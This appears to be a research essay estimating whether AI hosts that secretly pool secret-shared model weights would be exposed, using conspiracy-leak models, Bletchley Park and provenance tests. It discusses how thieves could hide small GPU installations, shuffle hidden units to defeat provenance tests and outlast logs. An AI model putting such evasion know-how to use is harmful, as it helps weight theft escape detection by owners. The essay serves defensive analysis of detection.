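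| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimate of p | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8% | 38% |

With the lowest p, the expected number of leaks from 20 people over 10 years is 20 × 10 × 0.00000409, or about 0.0008, which means a 0.08% chance of a leak. The highest p is 60 times larger and gives a 4.8% chance. The three cases don't show which figure would suit the staff of two AI companies.

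### When the group grows or shrinks

The formula assumes that N stays the same. To cover a single past event whose participants gradually die, Grimes put the number of survivors into the same formula. In one of his examples, 5,000 people know a secret, p is 5 in a million, and half the remaining group disappears every 10 years. By his calculation, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell. The chance should never fall, because a secret that is out cannot become secret again.

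A reader spotted the mistake within three days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared the falling curve to dead patients springing back to life. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explains that the formula treated the group as if it had been at its final, smaller size all along. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with

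L = 1 − exp(−∫ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

where the integral runs from 0 to t and N(s) is the number of people who know at time s. The new version adds up the risk year by year, using the size of the group in each year. In the example, the chance of exposure becomes about 20% after 14 years and 29% after 50, compared with 12% and 4% under the old formula. Grimes's main conclusions did not change, because they rested on groups of constant size.

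A group that had pooled a model's weights might well grow. Suppose 20 people know at first, and the hosts have to tell five more every year to keep the restored model running. People who leave the companies still know the secret, so after 10 years the group has 70 members. Together they have had to keep the secret for 450 person-years, compared with 200 if the group had stayed at 20. With the highest p, this raises the chance of exposure from 4.8% to about 10%.

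### How many people really knew

Grimes deliberately counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, though he says this is very unlikely. Dividing the same leak among more people makes each person seem less likely to leak, which lowers p and favours the conspirators. If a theory about a vast conspiracy fails even with p this low, it will also fail with a realistic p. He also used high numbers for the other cases, counting the current officers of the whole Public Health Service and the modern staff of the FBI laboratory.

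This is a reasonable way to argue against very large conspiracies, but it gives a poor estimate for a small one. Robbins thinks only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have been involved in PRISM. If 300 people knew, p is a hundred times higher, at about 0.0004, and the chance that a group of 20 is exposed within 10 years rises from 0.08% to about 8%. For the FBI scandal, counting only the 28 hair examiners instead of 500 staff would raise the result from 4.8% to 57%, though 28 is probably too few, since Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis. The estimate for the same 20 people therefore ranges from 0.08% to 57%, depending on which scandal is used and who is counted.

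Grimes counted just as broadly when he applied the formula to conspiracy theories, where a larger count raises the calculated chance of exposure. For the moon landings, he used NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 and found a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) suggests that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed a hoax. With 300 people and Grimes's p, reaching 95% would take more than 2,400 years. If p is recalculated as though only 300 people had known at the NSA too, it would take about 26 years.

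Grimes defends his large estimates of how many people would know about a scientific conspiracy by arguing that anyone who worked with the data would notice the fraud. This is plausible for climate research, which thousands of scientists check independently. It is much less plausible for the theory that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer, for which he counted the entire staff of eight companies. As Hagen points out, if one company had found a cure and suppressed it, employees of the other seven would have had no way of knowing.

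It is also unclear whether N should include people who notice something without taking part. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators, so their cases cannot show how often conspirators talk. Hagen answers that all three still worked inside the institutions they exposed, where they were more likely than outsiders to find out. Similarly, at a company that had pooled its share, an engineer who came across an unfamiliar model on the company's machines might report it. The number of people in such a position depends on how the company organises its work, and the conspirators may not know it.

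### Why small groups escape the argument

Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, accepts that a theory involving tens of thousands of people has a problem, but points out that many conspiracies would need only a few people and no later recruits. Using Grimes's formula and lowest value of p, Ross calculates that a conspiracy of 100 people would have only a 4% chance of exposure in 100 years. The chance would take about 7,300 years to reach 95%.

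Although the formula cannot rule out a small conspiracy, these figures don't show that one is safe from exposure. With the highest p, the same 100 people have a 91% chance of exposure within a century. Grimes chose the low value of p to be generous to conspirators, so it is misleading to use it to predict how long they will last.

Grimes largely agrees about small groups. He calculates that at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for 10 years with less than a 5% chance of exposure, and at most 125 could do so for a century. He thinks secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), he again focuses on very large conspiracies, and concedes that a single event known to only a few people might in principle stay secret.

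Ross's condition that the group needs no new members would fit two hosts that restored the weights once and stored them on a disk. It would fit less well if they used the model every day, because they would have to replace staff and tell the new staff what they were running.

### Estimates from secrets that came out

Hagen objects that Grimes could study only secrets that had already come out, which are a biased sample of all secrets. If the true p at the NSA was a tenth of Grimes's lowest estimate, a programme like PRISM would have had only a 7% chance of exposure within six years. But if there had been 14 such programmes, about one would have come out in that time, and a researcher with only that one to study would have concluded that NSA staff were ten times as likely to talk as they really were.

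Ross argues that conspiracies that stay hidden may punish leakers more harshly or choose their members more carefully, so even a hundred exposed cases could give the wrong p for them. In the online discussion that nmrqip started, the paper's editor, Chris Bauch, responded to complaints about the small sample by saying that three estimates were better than none.

Grimes admits that estimating p from exposed cases might make it too high, but he expects his other choices, which lower p, to outweigh this. He adds that even fairly small conspiracies, such as Watergate, came to light quickly, but Watergate is a weak example because it is also an exposed case. His overstated staff numbers are a better defence because they may have lowered p a hundredfold, though nobody can say whether that is enough to offset the bias.

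Hagen also disputes the 25 years Grimes used for how long the Tuskegee secret lasted. Grimes started counting in 1947, when penicillin was available and withholding it was clearly unethical, but the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the estimate of p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about who knew. Hagen considers the study a precedent for thousands of people keeping a secret for four decades. The formula allows for that, since even with Grimes's p it gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. Tuskegee is also an odd precedent, because the researchers published their results in medical journals throughout.

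### Leaks that change nothing

Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. According to Hagen, this was not true even of the three cases Grimes used. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. None of the three had nearly as much effect as Snowden, who brought proof. Buxtun tried several times to stop the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A group that included Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the FBI scandal became public.

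Grimes measured the time until a leak exposed the secret, so his p is the yearly chance that someone talks and is believed. The chance that someone talks at all must be higher. Ross gives the example of a drunken confession to a stranger in a bar, which would probably expose nothing.

In a group that had pooled model weights, only some members could prove what they said. If 20 people know but only five can copy the restored weights, any of the 20 could start a rumour, but only those five could leak a sample for the owner to check. Using N = 20 would then overstate the chance of a leak with proof by a factor of about four, unless the other 15 could show emails or contracts instead.

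### People who influence each other

The formula also assumes that whether a person stays silent in a given year doesn't depend on whether they did in earlier years or on whether others do. Ross doubts both assumptions. Someone who has kept a secret for 10 years has shown they can keep it, so they are probably less likely to talk in the next year than a newcomer is. Members can also threaten each other, so one person's silence may depend on another's.

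The chance of exposure can depend heavily on whether people decide independently to talk. Suppose each of 20 people has a 5% chance of talking over some period. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 64%. If they all follow a leader, so that either all of them talk or none do, the chance is 5%, the same as for one person. A real group would probably fall somewhere in between. Two companies that had committed a crime together would have strong reasons to watch each other.

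The yearly chance of exposure may also rise with time. Robbins points out that people become less careful with some secrets as those secrets come to matter less, and that a secret can still leak after someone who knew it dies, if their papers are found. A quarrel between the two companies could give several people a reason to talk in the same year. Barbara Walker reported her husband's spying after about 15 years of silence.

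### A secret that thousands of people kept

Another way to estimate p is from a secret that lasted. If something has not happened in n cases, its probability is unlikely to be more than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, as long as n is more than 30. The 3 comes from the same Poisson result that Grimes used. If three leaks were expected, the chance of having none would be exp(−3), or about 5%. For secrets, n can be the person-years for which the secret was kept.

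The British success against Enigma is a good test because so many people worked on it. Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, had nearly 10,000 staff in 1945, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*. Three-quarters of them were women, few of whom were older than 24, so most of the staff probably lived into the 1970s. From 1945 until Gustave Bertrand's book in 1973, they managed about 280,000 person-years of silence:

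3 / 280,000 ≈ 0.000011

The upper limit for p is therefore about 11 in a million. British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000) puts the number of people at 12,000, which lowers the limit to about 9 in a million. Both limits are a little more than twice Grimes's lowest estimate and far below his highest. Twenty people as discreet as Bletchley Park's staff would have at most about a 0.2% chance of exposure in 10 years.

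But this calculation, like the one for the NSA, counts everyone who worked there. The National Archives' *The secret listeners*, a talk about Bletchley Park, describes couples who met there, married, and still kept the details of their work from each other long after the war. A clerk who indexed messages may not have known enough to reveal that the British had broken Enigma. If only 1,000 people knew enough, the limit for p rises to about 110 in a million, and the chance of exposure for the 20 people could be as high as 2%.

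Some leaks may also have gone undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for an adverse effect. Nobody could have counted the veterans who told a husband or a sister. John Cairncross had also passed the secret to Moscow during the war, so the limit applies only to public exposure after 1945.

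Even the public silence was incomplete. *Policing the Past* (2004), a history of how British governments protected intelligence secrets, notes that a Polish book describing work on Enigma appeared in 1967 but was largely ignored. If we count that book as the end of the silence, the limit for p rises only to about 14 in a million. When F. W. Winterbotham published his account in 1974, the government chose not to oppose it. Some officials hoped his account would improve the reputation of British intelligence, which the Soviet agent Kim Philby's memoirs had damaged.

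Until then, the state had protected the secret by screening the memoirs of generals and ministers and making official historians promise in writing to hide the codebreaking. It could also prosecute anyone who talked. Yet according to *Policing the Past*, intelligence chiefs doubted in 1945 that the secret would last even a few years. They worried less about their staff than about historians, who might compare German and British records and wonder how the Allies had reacted so fast.

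Two companies could not screen former employees' memoirs or prosecute them for revealing the crime. Their employees would also not feel, as many Bletchley Park veterans did, that they had a duty to their country to keep quiet, though fear of prison might be just as effective. Bletchley Park is famous partly because its secret lasted so long, so using it as the example makes people look more discreet than they usually are. Using PRISM may have the opposite effect.

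## Which of these channels could expose pooled model weights

If the veterans of Bletchley Park are any guide, 20 discreet people could probably keep quiet about pooled weights for ten years. Anyone who still expects the theft to come to light is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. Past thefts left traces beyond the act of stealing, such as telegrams, payments and a spouse's memories.
2. Pooling would leave such traces too.
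3. Someone outside the group could reach them.
4. They would show that the hosts had pooled their shares, and not that someone had hacked a server or distilled the model.
5. They would surface while exposure still mattered.

Suppose that for one channel, such as a talkative colleague, each of premises 2 to 5 has a 70% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or 24%. But the owner needs only one channel to work, and five independent channels like this one would give a 75% chance that at least one does. These numbers are invented, and real channels are not independent. For example, a group that writes nothing down leaves no documents for defectors, codebreakers, police officers or historians.

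### Three ways to combine the shares

In each of these invented scenarios, an owner has split a model's weights between two hosts. The chance of exposure depends on who combines the shares.

In the first, two engineers at each host secretly copy their employer's share. One of the four adds the shares together on a rented machine and sells the restored weights to a foreign company. Neither host's management knows.

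In another scenario, a government orders both hosts to hand over their shares and forbids them to tell anyone. Two rival companies could both obey the same state, even though competition may keep them from helping each other. Hosts in two countries that distrust each other would be harder to compel.

In the last case, a spy service breaks into each host's network and copies its share. The hosts have kept their promise not to collude, but the service still ends up with the restored weights. A single service only has to succeed twice, so it doesn't need to coordinate with another attacker. *P²RAG* repeats an argument from Microsoft that attackers who separately break into different systems may be unable to coordinate, but that may only be true of unrelated criminals. The paper also mentions that the messaging service Signal uses secure hardware from several makers for one of its systems, so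 that it doesn't have to trust only one. Two hosts with different equipment would likewise force the spies to find two ways in.

Cryptographic schemes that give a participant proof that the secret was illicitly restored could help only against the engineers. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude the case in which one party controls enough shares to restore the secret, because that party doesn't need to collude with anyone. A government or spy service that held both shares would be such a party.

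### What traces pooling would leave

The first premise holds for every known theft, but undiscovered thefts are missing from the record. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, warns that organisations underestimate the problem because they take a lack of evidence for it as evidence that it doesn't exist.

Pooling would probably leave fewer traces than traditional espionage. John Walker and Robert Hanssen delivered secrets for many years, and each delivery was another chance to be noticed, whereas two hosts need only one transfer. A share of a small model fits on a memory stick, and the people who exchange the sticks never have to meet again. If the hosts use the model themselves, no payment is needed either.

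They also need fewer helpers. Someone has to combine the shares, convert the result into a format that ordinary software can run, and keep the model working. AI agents can now do much of this, and once the weights are restored, the stolen model can help too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) similarly raises the possibility that language models could soon replace some of the skilled staff a state needs to design a nuclear weapon and conceal the work.

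However, AI agents can also leave traces. A company that provides an agent online may keep records of its customers' requests, so a careful group would run the agent on its own machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests training AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. It adds that people could remove this behaviour, but whoever did so would become another potential informant.

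Running the model takes computers, which are harder to hide than a memory stick. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, for a total of 1,000 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips, and serving thousands of users would take many more. A host with thousands of chips could easily spare 13, though someone in its finance department might ask why those chips bring in no revenue.

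A buyer could run a small installation almost anywhere. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A centre with 1,000 needs only chillers like those in hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings. The paper cites a test in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones.

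The thieves may also reveal the theft by using the model too freely. Private use would avoid this, but selling access to a leading model could earn far more, and the buyer in the first scenario presumably bought the weights to make money. The British struggled to limit their use of Enigma messages, even under strict rules, and a company with sales targets might struggle more.

### What studies of AI agreements expect from informants and spies

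*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which considers how countries could enforce an agreement on AI, lists 28 ways outsiders might discover secret AI work. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best.

He also writes that AI research "appears more difficult to detect" than past programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Data centres and chips are the only inputs that take up noticeable space, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two well-known models with less computing capacity than eight H100s. By contrast, a uranium programme needs centrifuges and uranium, and inspectors in Libya could still find uranium particles on old equipment.

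Pooling could be harder to detect than research because people who steal a finished model don't need the many contributors who developed it. Baker and colleagues hope for informants because large groups are hard to keep quiet. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They also warn that informants become less useful if a violator confines the secret to a small, well-vetted group, or if AI replaces much of the staff.

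*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that insiders in a secret project might talk because they fear the AI they are building. The four engineers would have less reason to be afraid, because the model already exists and its owner offers it to customers, but they might worry if the buyer planned to remove the model's safeguards. The draft treaty relies mainly on its members' intelligence services and acknowledges that even they may struggle to detect secret efforts.

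These proposals also assume that governments are looking for violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year, but a programme that is easy to set up may still catch few people. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. Nobody watches AI hosts for violations in this way, and a national agency would need some reason to look into two of them.

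Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI. A halt would need verification, so he has reason to present verification as workable. This makes his doubts about detecting secret research more convincing.

An owner could borrow some of the proposed methods. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors. This would help an engineer at a host recognise a breach, since the engineer may not otherwise know that the company promised to keep its share apart. The owner could also pay for reports. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

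Other methods are weaker. Scher describes statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, which require few resources but would not stop a highly competent violator. The contract could also give the owner a right to surprise inspections, but the owner might never be suspicious enough to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, which Scher says no country has exercised.

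### How the channels compare

The entries in this table are judgements based on the historical cases, not measured rates. Each delay is the time from the theft until the owner has good evidence of it, and applies only if the channel works.

| Channel | What it needs | Engineers sell a copy | Government compels the hosts | Spy service breaks in | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Someone who knows, leaves and can prove it | Possible, mainly from the buyer's staff | Fair chance, since officials and host staff know | Fair chance, from the service's staff | 1 to 20 years |
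| Penetration agent | A source already inside the recipient | Only if the buyer interests a rival service | Possible | Possible | Months to 10 years |
| Intercepted messages or computer access | Someone who can read the right messages or files | Possible, especially during the sale | Possible | Possible | Weeks if read at once, decades if stored |
| Colleague, relative or business partner | A witness, and someone willing to act | Best chance | Weak, because talking may be a crime | Very weak, because the hosts' staff know nothing | 1 to 15 years |
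| Seized papers | A search, and files that survive | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | 2 to 20 years |
| Opened archive | Official records and a decision to release them | Only if a state bought the copy | Possible | Possible | 30 years or more |
| Use of the model | Answers or weights that outsiders can examine | Possible if the buyer sells access | Unlikely | Unlikely | Months, or never |
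| Hosts' own logs | Old logs, and a reason to read them | Possible after a tip | Very weak, because the hosts are hiding the transfer | Best early chance | Weeks to 2 years |

The engineers are the most exposed of the three groups. They have to find a buyer, and a company that refuses the offer can report it, as PepsiCo did. If they do sell, they have to explain the money to their families and colleagues. The buyer's staff could also talk. They may not be told the source of the weights, but a leading model that arrives on a disk is bound to make them wonder where it came from.

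More people would know about a government order, because lawyers have to draft it, the hosts' managers have to carry it out, and officials have to file the papers. But anyone who talks could go to prison, and if the order is lawful in that country, whistleblower laws may not help. A state can also impose far harsher penalties than the deposit-backed pacts that Kelkar and colleagues studied. Edward Snowden's disclosures show that one contractor with documents can still expose a secret programme. A rival intelligence service might learn of the order sooner, but it may prefer to copy the weights and keep quiet.

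In the double break-in, the hosts are victims and have reason to look for intruders. The BRICKSTORM break-ins suggest that skilled intruders could stay hidden for more than a year, by which time the host may have deleted the logs that would show what they took. Under secret sharing, one share reveals nothing by itself, so a host that discovers the theft of its share may decide that the loss is harmless. Only an owner who hears from both hosts can see the danger, so the contract should require each host to report every break-in.

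### What each kind of find would prove

A disk that held both hosts' shares would be the best evidence. An owner who had kept copies of the shares could compare them with the disk number by number. With the modulus of 101 used earlier, ten random numbers would match by accident about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and a real share contains billions of larger numbers. A match would prove that someone had brought the two shares together. It could have been the hosts themselves, a spy service that stole both shares, or a government that collected them.

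The hosts' lawyers could also blame the owner, who created both shares and could have put them on the disk. Dziembowski and colleagues similarly note that if the shares carry the owner's signature, an owner working with one host could use them to frame the other. Emails between the hosts would be much stronger evidence of pooling, while signs of intruders in both networks would suggest that outsiders stole both shares. However, thieves have little reason to keep the shares once they have restored the weights.

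Replacing the shares regularly would help date a theft. In the earlier example, host A holds 60 and host B holds 48. If A adds 10 and B subtracts 10, they hold 70 and 38, which still give the weight of 7. A disk containing 60 and 48 must hold copies from before the change. The change also makes stealing both shares harder. Spies who stole the 60 before it and the 38 after it would get 98 instead of 7, so they would have to steal from both hosts between two changes or also steal the number 10.

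Finding restored weights without the shares would prove that someone had copied the model, but not where the copy came from. It could have come from the developer's own servers or, as in the Mistral leak, from a customer. Rounding might narrow down the source. With the multiplier of 16 used earlier, a weight of 0.44 becomes 7, which converts back to 0.4375, so a copy restored from the shares would contain 0.4375 instead of the original 0.44. This wouldn't work if the owner had split the exact contents of the original file. The owner could identify the source more reliably by making tiny random changes to the weights before splitting them and keeping a record of the changes.

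Thieves who trained the restored model further would alter its weights, but the owner could still recognise it. Each layer of a model contains many small computing elements, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If one model comes from the other, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, whereas the pairs come out in random order if developers trained the models separately. Ten units would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million attempts, and a layer of a large model has thousands of units.

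Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs of models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Developers had trained one of the models on another 750 billion tokens after copying it. The researchers also confirmed that the leaked miqu model came from Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues designed another test that matches up the units first. It still worked after they retrained whole layers from scratch.

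These tests classify a distilled model as independent if its training began from its own random numbers, so they can distinguish copied weights from distillation. But the owner needs the suspect's weights to run them. A company that kept its model private would be unlikely to hand over the weights without a court order, and a judge would want other evidence first. Even a clear result would show only that someone had copied the model, not who did it or how.

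Similar answers are weaker evidence. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies models from repeated answers to 20 prompts. It picked the right model out of 115 81% of the time, or 90% with a trained classifier. But the right model was always on the list, and because the method chooses the closest match, it would also name a listed model when given a distilled model that wasn't on the list. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models on 250 factual questions, finds that more closely related models score as more similar, but that a model's outputs cannot reliably establish its exact origin.

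The owner would also have to rule out distillation, which is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A developer can also test whether a suspect model shows traces of the order of the developer's own training data, which is more specific evidence than similar answers. A model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this pattern for the test. A restored copy should show the same order, while a distilled model probably would not, because it was trained on different text. The tests require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Outsiders could verify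 the result only if the developer disclosed at least part of its training data. If the hosts used the restored model only privately, the developer would have no answers to test.

### Whether the evidence would come in time

A stolen model loses value quickly. Scher suggests that the open-source community may be several months behind the leading developers, so thieves who stole the best model one year might be able to download an equally good one for free the next. An owner who learned of the theft 20 years later, as MI5 did with Melita Norwood, could no longer prevent the loss.

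Late evidence could still lead to a lawsuit. US prosecutors generally have five years from the crime to charge someone with stealing trade secrets, so they could charge Greg Chung only with what he had done recently. An owner suing under federal law instead has three years from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it. The owner could therefore sue over a 15-year-old theft if it had not ignored obvious signs and the hosts still existed.

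Once a stolen model has lost its value, people may talk more freely about it, but the hosts may also delete it to free up disk space, which would destroy the best evidence.

Hosts that want to keep using a leading model have to steal repeatedly. Whenever the owner splits a new model's weights between them, they have to pool their shares again, so the thefts come to resemble John Walker's years of deliveries. Each transfer gives another engineer a chance to notice the theft. Even evidence of a theft from several models ago would be useful, because the owner could refuse to give the hosts the next model.
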